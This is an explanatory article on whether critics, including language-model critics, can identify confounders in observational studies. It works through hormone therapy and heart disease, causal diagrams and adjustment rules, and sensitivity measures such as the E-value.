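# Can automated critics reliably find confounders in causal claims made from observational data?

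## What is a confounder, and why can data alone not reveal it?

An observational study compares people who received something with people who did not, without the researcher deciding who received it. Epidemiologists call the supposed cause the exposure (a drug, say, or a diet) and the supposed effect the outcome (often an illness or a death). A confounder is a common cause of the two. It makes people more or less likely to have the exposure, and it also changes their chance of the outcome by a separate route. Unless the analysis adjusts for it, exposure and outcome can rise and fall together even though neither affects the other. Authors, reviewers and sceptical readers have always looked for confounders, and automated critics now do some of that work. These critics are language models, or systems built on them, that read a causal claim or a study and report its weaknesses.

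### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The standard cautionary example is hormone replacement therapy, which women take after menopause. By 1991 researchers had run about thirty observational studies of oestrogen and coronary heart disease, and *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease* (1991) pooled them. Of the 16 prospective studies, which followed women forward in time, 15 found less heart disease among oestrogen users. Overall, users had about half the risk of non-users. The pooled risk ratio (the outcome's risk among the exposed divided by its risk among the unexposed) was 0.56 across all the studies, and 0.50 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.56) across the prospective studies with an internal comparison group and the studies that imaged women's arteries. The benefit also had a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen lowers LDL cholesterol and raises HDL cholesterol. The review concluded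 that the benefit was "unlikely to be explained by confounding factors".

That narrow interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that users and non-users were different sorts of women to begin with.

Randomisation deals with that possibility by letting chance decide who gets the treatment, so a woman's income, habits or general health cannot influence who gets it. The groups can then differ at the start only by luck. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding* notes that such differences do happen, but the confidence interval reflects the uncertainty they create.

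*Randomized trial of estrogen plus progestin for secondary prevention* (1998) reported the first large trial result, from 2,763 women who already had coronary disease. Cholesterol improved as expected from the mechanism, with LDL 11% lower and HDL 10% higher on hormones than on placebo. But 172 women on hormones and 176 on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, a hazard ratio of 0.99.

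The Women's Health Initiative followed with two American trials in mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) covered 16,608 women who took either the combined pill or a placebo. The hazard ratio for heart disease, which is like a risk ratio but compares the rates of events over time, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), or 7 extra cases per 10,000 women per year. The trial stopped early because the pill's overall harms, including breast cancer, outweighed its benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported final ratios of 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) overall and 1.81 in the first year. The second trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* (2006) put its ratio at 0.95 (0.79 to 1.16),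 so none of the trials came near a halving of risk.

### How much of the gap was confounding?

Specialists still disagree about why some studies linked hormone therapy to a lower risk of heart disease. Some argue that the women who chose hormones were better off, and that better-off women have less heart disease whether or not they take hormones. Catalog of Bias treats hormone therapy as a seminal example of confounding because the reduced risk appeared in studies that had not adjusted for socioeconomic status or education, but not in studies that had.

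The other main explanation is timing. The hypothesis is that hormones protect the heart if a woman starts them near menopause, but do nothing or cause harm if she starts many years later. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the Women's Health Initiative started late, whereas women in the observational studies had generally started around menopause. If the hypothesis is right, the observational studies may have been roughly correct about the women in them. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (2007) split the combined trial data by years since menopause and found a hazard ratio of 0.76 for women within ten years of it, 1.10 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.28 for those twenty or more years past it. The trend did not meet the paper's own criterion for statistical significance. Later evidence has been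 more favorable. *Menopausal hormone therapy and women's health*, a review of reviews, cites four meta-analyses of trials that found less heart disease and fewer deaths among women under 60 or within ten years of menopause.

Timing alone probably doesn't fully explain the ratio of 0.50. In the combined trials, 0.50 is at the very edge of the interval for women within ten years of menopause (0.50 to 1.16) and outside the interval for women in their fifties (0.65 to 1.33). The best case for timing comes from oestrogen alone, the preparation that most of the early observational studies examined. There the ratio for women in their fifties was 0.63, with an interval of 0.36 to 1.08, which is compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit.

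The observational studies may also have gone wrong in how they selected users. Many compared women already on hormones with women not on them, so a woman who had a heart attack soon after starting, or who felt unwell and stopped, might never be counted as a user. Since the combined-pill trial found the largest excess of heart attacks in the first year, leaving out women harmed early would make the treatment look safer than it was. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* attributes many longstanding gaps between trials and observational studies to avoidable design flaws like this one, and *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* lists comparing exposed with unexposed time as a commonly cited reason for the hormone discrepancy.

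Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. They rearranged the records of the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit, into a sequence of imitation trials. Each trial took the women eligible at a given date and compared those who started combined therapy with those who did not, following both groups from that date. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up, close to the results of the real trial. They concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the discrepancy.

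This is fairly strong evidence against confounding as the whole story. Nobody had randomised the nurses, so if some unrecorded advantage of hormone users had produced their halved risk, changing the analysis should not have removed most of the reduction. The evidence isn't decisive, because the intervals are wide and women who have just started a drug may differ from the long-term users on whom the old analyses relied. At most, it seems one can say that selection and timing explain much of the reduction and confounding explains some unknown share.

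The gap has not closed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covered studies published from 2000 to 2019 and still found fewer heart attacks among users in the observational studies (0.79, interval 0.75 to 0.84). It noted that the women in trials were older and had more underlying disease. In November 2026, *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reported on a long-term study that found no added risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death at ages 45 to 59. It also quoted a speaker who said the US Food and Drug Administration had removed its boxed warning from hormone products a year earlier.

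### Twenty-eight against fifty-six

A confounder can make a treatment that has no effect on heart disease appear to halve the risk. In an invented example, disadvantaged women have a 10% risk of heart disease and advantaged women a 2% risk, whether or not they take the treatment. Advantaged women are more likely to take it, so 10% of 1,000 users are disadvantaged, compared with 45% of 1,000 non-users.

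| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 10 ill out of 100 | 45 ill out of 450 |
| Advantaged | 18 ill out of 900 | 11 ill out of 550 |
| All women | 28 ill out of 1,000 | 56 ill out of 1,000 |

The bottom row gives a risk ratio of 28/56, or 0.5. The rows above it show that users and non-users have the same risk within each group, 10% in one and 2% in the other, so the true ratio is 1 in both. The overall risk in each column is an average of those two risks with different weights (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.028 for users, and 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.056 for non-users). The difference in overall risk comes entirely from the weights.

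A researcher who recorded each woman's social position could compare women of the same position and see the effect disappear, which is the simplest form of adjustment. Without that record, the researcher has only the bottom row, and social position is an unmeasured confounder in that study.

### Why more of the same data cannot help

Take the bottom row by itself. At least three accounts of the world produce it exactly.

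In the first, there is no confounder, and the treatment halves everyone's risk, from 5.6% to 2.8%. In the second, the one just described, the treatment does nothing. In the third, the treatment raises every woman's risk by a quarter, to 12.5% for the disadvantaged and 2.5% for the advantaged, but only 3% of users are disadvantaged. The expected number of cases among 1,000 users is then 30 × 0.125 + 970 × 0.025, which is again 28.

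| Account | Ill among 1,000 users | Ill among 1,000 non-users | Ill if none of the 2,000 took it | Ill if all 2,000 took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment halves risk | 28 | 56 | 112 | 56 |
| No effect, hidden common cause | 28 | 56 | 84 | 84 |
| Treatment harms, hidden common cause | 28 | 56 | about 78 | 98 |

All three accounts fit everything the study can observe, but they differ on what would happen if women took the treatment or left it alone, which is what a doctor wants to know. A larger study wouldn't help distinguish them. With a million women in each column, we would expect 28,000 cases against 56,000 under all three, and the 95% interval would narrow around 0.5 whichever was true. If the second or third account is true, the larger study only gives a more precise wrong estimate of the treatment's effect.

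Any association in a table of exposure against outcome can be explained without a causal effect. The population could consist of four hidden types of women: those bound to take the treatment and fall ill, those bound to take it and stay well, those bound not to take it and fall ill, and those bound not to take it and stay well. If each type makes up the share of the population shown in the table, the result is exactly the observed data. The treatment has no effect in this population, because a woman's type determines both whether she takes it and whether she falls ill.

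Adjusting for the variables a study recorded rules out some of these alternative explanations but not all of them, because an unrecorded confounder could still produce the association within each subgroup, such as 55-year-old non-smoking women with a degree. Elaborate statistical methods have the same limit. Catalog of Bias describes a study of the diabetes drug metformin that used propensity scores. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, given the recorded variables, and it lets researchers compare users with non-users who were about equally likely to get the drug. The study still found fewer cancers among users, but the randomised evidence so far shows no convincing sign of any effect.

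Nobody believes the four types exist, but the reasons for dismissing them come from knowledge of how women and doctors choose treatments and of what causes heart disease, none of which is in the table. Judging very large effects also takes outside knowledge. Catalog of Bias observes that no plausible confounder could account for what general anaesthesia does to a patient, but judging what is plausible depends on experience of how strong real confounders tend to be. To read an association as an effect, a researcher needs an identification assumption, which is a condition that justifies the step but cannot be fully tested in the data. The usual assumption is that the analysis has adjusted for every important confounder. Other kinds of data, such as a randomised trial or an outcome that the exposure could not possibly affect, can help test it, but someone has to know enough to look for them.

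### What a critic has to supply

Such knowledge can be quite specific. Catalog of Bias describes a review of ten studies on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, and Parkinson's disease. The six studies that had not adjusted for cholesterol together showed a protective effect, with a relative risk of 0.75. The four that had adjusted for it gave 1.04 (0.68 to 1.59). People take statins because their cholesterol is high, and people with high cholesterol have a lower risk of Parkinson's, so statin users would look protected even if the drug had no effect on the disease. The intervals are too wide to settle the question, but the criticism is a good one because it identifies a variable, explains how that variable affects both exposure and outcome, and predicts the direction of the error.

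Confounding can make a drug look better or worse than it is. Statin users looked healthier than they should have, but with the heart drug digoxin the error went the other way. Non-randomised studies showed more deaths among patients who took digoxin, even after adjustment, while a randomised trial showed no such increase. Doctors had probably been giving it to sicker patients. A critic who assumes that users of a drug are always the healthy, careful ones would get the direction of the digoxin error wrong.

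Recall is the share of a study's real flaws that a critic finds. Precision is the share of the critic's criticisms that are correct. A false alarm is a flaw reported where there is none. If a paper has four real flaws and a critic reports ten, three of them real, recall is 75%, precision is 30%, and there are seven false alarms. Raising recall tends to lower precision, since a critic can find more of the real flaws by objecting to everything.

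A critic can safely say that "unmeasured confounding may remain" in any observational study, because an explanation without a causal effect always fits the data, but the remark tells the author nothing. A fair test has to give credit for naming the right variable in the right study, so the testers must already know the answer. Real controversies seldom provide that answer. A critic who had objected in 1991 that hormone users were richer than non-users would have had a good point, but 35 years later specialists still could not say how much of the 0.50 that difference explains.

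## How does a causal diagram show what to adjust for?

The objection that hormone users were richer than non-users rests on two causal claims: that social position affects who takes hormones, and that it affects heart disease by a separate route. In a causal diagram, each such claim is an arrow from cause to effect. The diagram is formally called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, because every link has a direction and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

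Researchers had long sketched such diagrams informally. The computer scientist Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave exact rules for reading them, and *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) brought the rules to epidemiologists. A small diagram of hormone therapy and heart disease is enough to show how they work. It has seven arrows:

- social position → therapy, and social position → heart disease
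- therapy → cholesterol, and cholesterol → heart disease
- therapy → heart disease, for any effect that doesn't go through cholesterol
- therapy → hospital admission, and heart disease → hospital admission

Some evidence supports the less obvious arrows. *Coronary Artery Disease in Women* notes that hormone users tended to have higher socioeconomic status. *Coronary Heart Disease in Postmenopausal Women with Type II Diabetes Mellitus* notes that vascular and clotting events rose soon after women started therapy in the two large trial programmes, and such events put people in hospital. The diagram is still far too simple for real use.

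### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries an association depends on the pattern of arrows at each variable along it.

In the chain therapy → cholesterol → heart disease, cholesterol is a mediator. This path carries part of the therapy's effect, and comparing only women with the same cholesterol blocks it. In the fork therapy ← social position → heart disease, social position is a confounder, and comparing women of the same social position blocks the path.

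Colliders work the opposite way. In therapy → admission ← heart disease, two arrows meet at admission, and the path carries no association unless the analysis opens it by adjusting for admission. Suppose a hospital admits women only for blood clots or heart disease. An admitted woman without a clot must have heart disease, so the two conditions are linked among patients even if they are unrelated in the population. Adjusting for something the collider causes, such as the hospital bill, can also open the path.

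### The back-door criterion

Some paths from therapy to heart disease start with an arrow pointing into therapy. These are the back-door paths, and they carry association that isn't an effect of the therapy. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the back-door criterion as two conditions on an adjustment set, the variables that the analysis holds fixed:

1. No variable in the set is a descendant of the exposure, meaning something the exposure affects directly or through other variables.
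2. The set blocks every back-door path.

The hormone diagram has four paths from therapy to heart disease.

| Path | Open before adjustment? | Effect of adjusting for the middle variable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy → heart disease | Yes | There is no middle variable |
| Therapy → cholesterol → heart disease | Yes | Removes part of the effect |
| Therapy ← social position → heart disease | Yes | Removes confounding |
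| Therapy → admission ← heart disease | No | Creates a false association |

Cholesterol and admission are both descendants of therapy, so the first condition rules them out. Only the third path is a back-door path, and adjusting for social position blocks it, so the adjustment set is social position alone.

Given such a set, the effect follows from a formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, s) P(s)

The term do(x) means that someone sets the exposure to x for everybody, instead of letting people choose. The right-hand side averages the risk over the levels s of the adjustment set, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. In the earlier invented example, 550 of the 2,000 women were disadvantaged and had a 10% risk, and the other 1,450 had a 2% risk. The formula gives a risk of 0.10 × 0.275 + 0.02 × 0.725 = 0.042 both with and without the treatment, so the misleading ratio of 0.5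 becomes 1.

If the diagram is right, any set of variables that meets the back-door criterion is a valid adjustment set. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (2012) shows that some valid adjustment sets don't meet the criterion.

### Adjusting for cholesterol or hospital admission

Take the same invented table and change only the labels, so that the "disadvantaged" women become women with high cholesterol after treatment began. Suppose also that users and non-users were alike at the start. Far fewer users than non-users now have high cholesterol. Adjusting still moves the ratio from 0.5 to 1, but this time 0.5 was the right answer. The therapy halved heart disease by lowering cholesterol, and the adjustment erased the effect. (The adjusted figure does answer a narrower question, which is whether the therapy works by any other route.)

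The numbers in the two tables are identical, so no statistical test could show which one applies. In *Principles of confounder selection*, VanderWeele (2019) likewise notes that methods that choose variables by their associations alone cannot in general distinguish confounders from mediators, because that requires knowing which variable came first.

Researchers faced this choice in the original hormone debate. Bush, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (1987), in *Cardiovascular mortality and noncontraceptive use of estrogen in women*, followed 2,270 women for an average of 8.5 years and found a relative risk of cardiovascular death of 0.37 among oestrogen users, after adjusting for age, blood pressure and smoking. Their further analyses suggested that much of the protection came through HDL cholesterol, which would make HDL a mediator. But if healthier or better-off women both had higher HDL and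 took oestrogen more often, HDL would also have been a proxy for a confounder. In the 1998 trial, hormone treatment raised HDL without reducing coronary events, which is some evidence against HDL being a mediator, at least for women who already had heart disease.

Sometimes a variable is both a confounder and a mediator. VanderWeele gives the example of exercise, body weight and heart disease. Exercise lowers weight, but heavy people also find it harder to exercise. If a study measures weight and exercise at the same time, researchers can't tell whether the measured weight is a cause or an effect of exercise. If the study measures them repeatedly, researchers can adjust for weight as measured in the round before the exercise measurement.

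Adjusting for a mediator can also create bias. Suppose a poor diet raises cholesterol and also damages the heart by other means, and the study did not record diet. Cholesterol is then a collider between therapy and diet. Among women with high cholesterol, therapy users have it despite the therapy, so they probably eat worse than non-users. This makes the therapy look more harmful than it is.

An example with hospital admission uses a therapy that has no effect on heart disease. Fifty of 1,000 users and 50 of 1,000 non-users have heart disease, and the hospital admits all of them. It also admits 10% of the other users, because of side effects, and 2% of the other non-users.

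| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Heart disease, admitted women | 50 of 145 (34%) | 50 of 69 (72%) |

A study of hospital patients would find a risk ratio of 0.48 for a therapy that does nothing except cause side effects. That is about the same as the famous halving of risk.

### M-bias

Both of those mistakes involve variables that the therapy affects, but adjusting for a variable measured before the therapy can also be a mistake.

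Suppose some doctors are keener to intervene than others. Keen doctors order more heart scans and prescribe more hormone therapy, but have no other influence on heart disease. A family history of heart disease also leads to scans and raises a woman's risk, but it doesn't affect whether she takes hormone therapy. The path is hormone therapy ← keen doctor → scan ← family history → heart disease. With keen doctor and family history drawn at the top, the path looks like the letter M, which is why the bias is called M-bias.

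The scan is a collider, so the path is closed and the simple comparison of users with non-users is correct. But the scan looks like a confounder, because it came before the therapy and is associated with both therapy and heart disease. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, say that traditional econometrics textbooks would recommend adjusting for such a variable.

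Suppose half of 2,000 women have a keen doctor, and 80% of those women take hormones, compared with 20% of the others. In both groups, one woman in five has a family history of heart disease. The risk of heart disease is 10% with a family history and 2% without, and the hormones have no effect on it. Users and non-users then have the same overall risk, 3.6%. If the women scanned are those with a keen doctor, a family history or both, the risk among scanned women is 3.9% for users and 6.4% for non-users, a ratio of 0.61. The risks differ because scanned women without a keen doctor all have a family history, and most of them are non-users.

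The example is extreme because only the two causes lead to a scan. Weaker effects would give a smaller bias. Adjusting for the doctor or the family history as well would remove the bias.

In some diagrams a variable is both a confounder and a collider. If the scan results also influenced both prescribing and later heart disease, every valid adjustment set would have to include the scan and at least one other variable. Pearl works through a diagram with such a variable.

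### When nobody can draw the whole diagram

Using the back-door criterion requires a complete diagram, including the arrows among the candidate confounders, and analysts seldom know that much. VanderWeele compares two common shortcuts. Adjusting for everything that precedes the exposure risks M-bias. Adjusting only for known common causes of the exposure and outcome can leave out a variable that would remove confounding. For example, if social position went unrecorded but affected heart disease only through smoking, adjusting for smoking would block the path from social position to heart disease, even if smoking had no influence on who takes hormones.

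Under his alternative, the disjunctive cause criterion, the analyst adjusts for every pre-exposure variable that causes the exposure, the outcome or both. This rule includes smoking but excludes the scan in the M-bias example, because the scan causes neither the exposure nor the outcome. The rule is also guaranteed to remove confounding if adjusting for some subset of the measured variables would.

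VanderWeele adds two qualifications. The first is to leave out any known instrumental variable, which is one that affects the exposure and is related to the outcome only through it. A doctor's readiness to prescribe could be one. If some confounding remains, adjusting for an instrument can increase the bias, because it removes unconfounded differences in exposure and so makes confounded differences a larger share of those that remain. The second is to include proxies for an unmeasured common cause, such as postcode for social position, which usually reduces bias.

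The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the measured variables aren't enough, which is probably the usual situation in observational research. The analyst must also answer the two questions correctly for every variable. Ikram (2019), in *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele*, adds that the rule can select redundant variables, which causes statistical problems. When a variable might be either a confounder or a mediator, he suggests reporting the result both with and without adjusting for it.

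Different rules for choosing adjustment variables can select different variables from the same diagram. *Blood and skin carotenoid levels*, a study of plant pigments and gum disease, applied four rules to its own diagram. The common-cause rule selected sex, age, smoking, drinking and sugar intake. The back-door criterion added education, and the other two rules added oral care habits. None selected body mass index or diabetes, because the diagram treated both as mediators. But the study measured everyone only once, so its data could not confirm that they were mediators.

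### The variables that are missing

Once someone has drawn a diagram, finding the adjustment set is routine. An analyst can type the arrows into a program such as DAGitty, which computes the sets of variables that satisfy the rules. For the hormone diagram, the adjustment set is social position.

If the diagram also includes an unrecorded tendency to look after one's health, with arrows to both therapy and heart disease, no set of recorded variables blocks every back-door path, so the program will find no valid set. Adjustment can still be worthwhile. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* warns that software may reject a set chosen by VanderWeele's rule because some confounding would remain, even when it is the best set available.

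Occasionally, researchers can use a diagram to estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder. Pearl describes a case in which a hidden gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer, and then combine them. Cholesterol could not be used this way in the hormone diagram, because the therapy may affect the heart by other routes.

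All these calculations assume the diagram is correct. Pearl points out that its real assumptions are the missing arrows. Drawing an arrow only allows for an effect, which might be zero, while leaving it out asserts that there is none. Missing variables matter in the same way. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, state that a causal diagram must include any common cause of two variables already in it, even an unmeasured one. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, list omitting unmeasured variables among the main weaknesses of diagrams in practice.

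Data can expose some mistakes in a diagram, but not always the serious ones. The hormone diagram has no arrow from social position to cholesterol, so among women who all take the therapy, rich and poor should have the same cholesterol. They almost certainly don't, given differences in diet. But adding that arrow doesn't change what to adjust for, since adjusting for social position still blocks every back-door path. Adding the hidden tendency to look after one's health would change the answer completely, but it wouldn't alter any of the diagram's predictions about the recorded variables, so data on those variables can't reveal the omission.

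This is why drawing the diagram is the hard part for a critic, whether human or language model. A long list of variables associated with both exposure and outcome isn't necessarily good criticism. Someone who named cholesterol as an overlooked confounder of hormone therapy would be mistaken, and an author who then adjusted for it could turn a correct estimate into a wrong one.

### Asking doctors why they treated one patient and not another

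Often somebody knows what the missing variable is. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn what it is from the people who made the treatment decisions.

The paper's example is mechanical ventilation in intensive care. In three hospital databases, ventilation appeared to raise the risk of death among the patients who received it, even after adjustment for age, sex, a severity score and physiological measurements. The paper calls this a near-certain sign of unmeasured confounding, because experts would strongly reject the idea that ventilation harmed these patients overall. A doctor may see that a patient is struggling to breathe, but the database may have no field for it.

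Any variable that influenced the doctor's decision must have been available to the doctor. But asking a doctor to list the unmeasured common causes of ventilation and death is asking a lot. The proposal is to show the doctor two patients, one ventilated and one not, and ask why the decisions differed. The choice of pairs matters, because if the ventilated patient had a higher severity score, the doctor can simply cite the score, which is already in the data. The paper compares several ways of choosing:

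- Exact matching pairs patients with the same recorded values.
- Propensity matching pairs patients whose records gave them the same probability of ventilation.
- Dominance pairs a ventilated patient with an unventilated one who looked at least as sick on every recorded measure, for instance a severity score of 5 against 10.
- Random pairing serves as the baseline.

The main assumption, monotonicity, is that a higher value of the hidden variable never makes treatment less likely. Among patients with identical records, if π(u) is the probability of ventilation at hidden severity u, the ratio of ventilated to unventilated patients at that severity is π(u)/(1 − π(u)). Under monotonicity this ratio never falls as u rises, so ventilated patients tend to have higher hidden severity than unventilated ones.

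With several hidden variables, the proof also assumes that they rise together. The paper gives a counterexample in which patients nearly always have one of two hidden conditions but not both, and only the first leads to treatment. The second condition then appears in about 12% of treated patients and 88% of untreated ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. The paper calls this unlikely in intensive care, where organs tend to fail together.

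They tested the pairing strategies on partly simulated data. The patients' recorded measurements were real, as were ten hidden conditions that software extracted from clinical notes, but a model generated the treatments and deaths. Exact matching and dominance did best, propensity matching came next, and random pairs were always worst. This supports the theory about pairing, but it doesn't show how well doctors would do, because the score was the calculated probability that an ideal respondent, choosing at random among all the ways the treated patient was worse off, would pick one of the hidden conditions.

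The researchers then returned to the real ventilation decisions, again without interviewing any clinicians. They used a language model trained on the notes to predict who would be ventilated. They then deleted one condition at a time from a ventilated patient's notes and checked whether the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. Of the 20 most frequent candidates across 2,000 matched pairs, they judged 17 clinically plausible, including fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and low oxygen.

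Adjusting for these candidates made no statistically significant difference to the estimate, and ventilation still appeared to raise mortality. Plečko and colleagues suspect this is because even highly relevant conditions appear in the notes of only a minority of patients. The notes may also omit the most important confounders, or some of the candidates may not be confounders. Pneumonia and collapsed lung, for example, can be complications of ventilation as well as reasons for it. If a doctor wrote the note after ventilation began, adjusting for them could be the same mistake as adjusting for cholesterol.

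## How strong would a missed confounder have to be to overturn a result?

Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for a result. This calculation is called a sensitivity analysis, and the best-known early example was about cigarettes.

### Cornfield's inequality

In studies from the 1950s, smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the excess risk was too great for such an indirect explanation.

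Suppose Fisher was right and smoking does nothing. Write p₁ for the share of smokers who carry the gene, p₀ for the share of non-smokers who do, and RR for the observed risk ratio. Cornfield's inequality is then

p₁ / p₀ ≥ RR

If a gene explained why smokers got nine times as much lung cancer as non-smokers, and only carriers ever got the disease, the gene would be exactly nine times as common among smokers. But non-carriers can get lung cancer too, and adding the same background risk to both groups pulls the risk ratio towards 1, so the gene has to be at least nine times as common among smokers. It also can't be a common gene, because if 12% of non-smokers carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them. Nobody had found such a factor.

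Under a later condition, the gene must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least RR. A confounder can meet both conditions and still be too weak to overturn the result, because each condition treats the other association as unlimited.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, put the two associations into one formula. Let a be the confounder's association with the exposure, meaning how many times more common it is in one exposure group than in the other. Let b be its association with the outcome, meaning how many times higher the risk is at its worst level than at its best. The most that such a confounder can inflate a risk ratio is the bounding factor:

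B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

A simple case shows where B comes from. Suppose an exposure has no effect, and a yes-or-no confounder multiplies risk by b. Everyone in the exposed group has the confounder, but only a fraction 1/a of the unexposed group does. The exposed then have b times the background risk, and the unexposed average b/a + (1 − 1/a) times the background risk, which is (a + b − 1)/a. Dividing the first by the second gives ab/(a + b − 1), which is B. If fewer of the exposed had the confounder and a stayed the same, the ratio would be smaller, so this is the worst case. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the same limit holds for a confounder with many levels, for several confounders combined, and for confounders whose effect differs between exposed and unexposed people.

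An early study found that smokers had 10.73 times the risk of lung cancer that non-smokers had. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and also multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 10.73 would meet the older conditions for explaining away this association. But its bounding factor, the most it could inflate the risk ratio, is only 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.91 (10.73 / 5.63).

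The title's "without assumptions" applies only to the claim that a confounder must satisfy the inequality to explain a result away. Concluding that real confounders fall short of it requires an assumption about how strong they are, as Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced the formula to a single number, the E-value. It is the minimum strength, as a risk ratio with both exposure and outcome, that a confounder needs to explain away a result. To get it, set a and b to the same value E and ask when the bounding factor equals the observed ratio:

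E² / (2E − 1) = RR

E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

The quadratic's other root is below 1, so it can't be a strength. The smoking study's ratio of 10.73 gives an E-value of 20.95. If a ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1. If the interval includes 1, that E-value is 1.

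### What a reader in 1991 would have made of it

The hormone studies' ratio of 0.50 inverts to 2.0, and 2 + √2 is 3.41. The same calculation for the interval limit of 0.56, which inverts to 1.79, gives 2.97. Some form of disadvantage could therefore explain away the halving of heart disease if it were 3.41 times as common among non-users and multiplied the risk by 3.41, beyond what the studies had already adjusted for. If one association is weaker, the other has to be stronger, so disadvantage that was only 2.5 times as common among non-users would have to multiply the risk by 6.

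These numbers would probably have reassured a reader. In a study of breastfeeding and ovarian cancer, the estimate was also 0.5, with an E-value of 3.4. VanderWeele and Ding call that estimate moderately robust, even though the E-value for its interval was only 1.8. In a study of formula feeding and infant deaths, the interval's E-value was 3.0, about the same as for hormones, and they call that evidence reasonably strong. They add that twofold or threefold effects are not especially common in biomedical and social research, and that variables with such effects on both exposure and outcome are rarer still.

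The trials then found nothing like a halving. That doesn't show that a confounder of strength 3.41 existed, because the E-value covers only confounding and not the way the studies selected their users. Confounding also didn't have to do all the work. The same formula gives the strength needed to turn any true ratio into 0.50, if one treats the trials' hazard ratios as risk ratios:

| True ratio | Where the figure comes from | Strength needed to produce 0.50 |
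|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No effect | 3.41 |
| 0.95 | Trial of oestrogen alone | 3.21 |
| 0.76 | Trials combined, women within ten years of menopause | 2.41 |
| 0.63 | Trial of oestrogen alone, women in their fifties | 1.83 |

If oestrogen really did cut heart disease by about a third in women who started early, a fairly ordinary confounder could have made the reduction look like a half. The E-value of 3.41 doesn't show this, because it measures only how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the whole reduction.

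The E-value also makes confounding look easier than it is, because it assumes the worst case. A confounder of strength 3.41 produces a ratio of 0.50 only if every non-user and 29% of users are disadvantaged. In the invented example from the start, where disadvantage explained the whole halving, 45% of non-users and 10% of users were disadvantaged, and disadvantage multiplied the risk by five. Those associations were 4.5 and 5, both well above the E-value. An analyst who knows how common the confounder is in each group can calculate the bias exactly instead of bounding it. In this example the bias is (1 + 4 × 0.45)/(1 + 4 × 0.10), or 2.0, whereas the bounding factor is 2.65.

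### Measured covariates as a yardstick

Whether an E-value of 2 is large or small depends on the outcome and on what the study has already adjusted for. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) says that an E-value of 2 may indicate a more robust result when the outcome is death from any cause than when it is suicide, because several known risk factors for suicide have risk ratios of 5 or even 10. Unrecorded income matters less in a study that adjusted for education, occupation and home ownership than in one that recorded only whether people went to college.

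The variables a study did record give a rough idea of how strong a missed confounder might be. Analysts can leave out each one in turn and see how much the estimate moves, or report how strongly each is associated with the outcome. If no measured variable has a ratio above 1.5, an unmeasured confounder with a ratio of 3.4 looks less likely, though the analysts may have failed to measure the important variables.

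Cinelli and Hazlett built this comparison into a method for regression in 2020. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cornfield's approach works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, whereas many studies estimate a difference by linear regression. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value measures strength as a share of variation. After adjustment for the recorded covariates, some variation in the exposure and the outcome remains. The robustness value is the share of that remaining variation, in both, that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. If the exposure itself explains a share p of the remaining variation in the outcome, the robustness value r solves

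r² / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p)

Inoue and colleagues calculated the robustness value using data on 1,461 Americans, comparing people with very low incomes in 1971 with everyone else. Low income was associated with a 6-percentage-point higher risk of death by 1992. It explained only 0.62% of the remaining variation in deaths, which gives a robustness value of 7.62% for the estimate and 2.73% for the lower end of its confidence interval.

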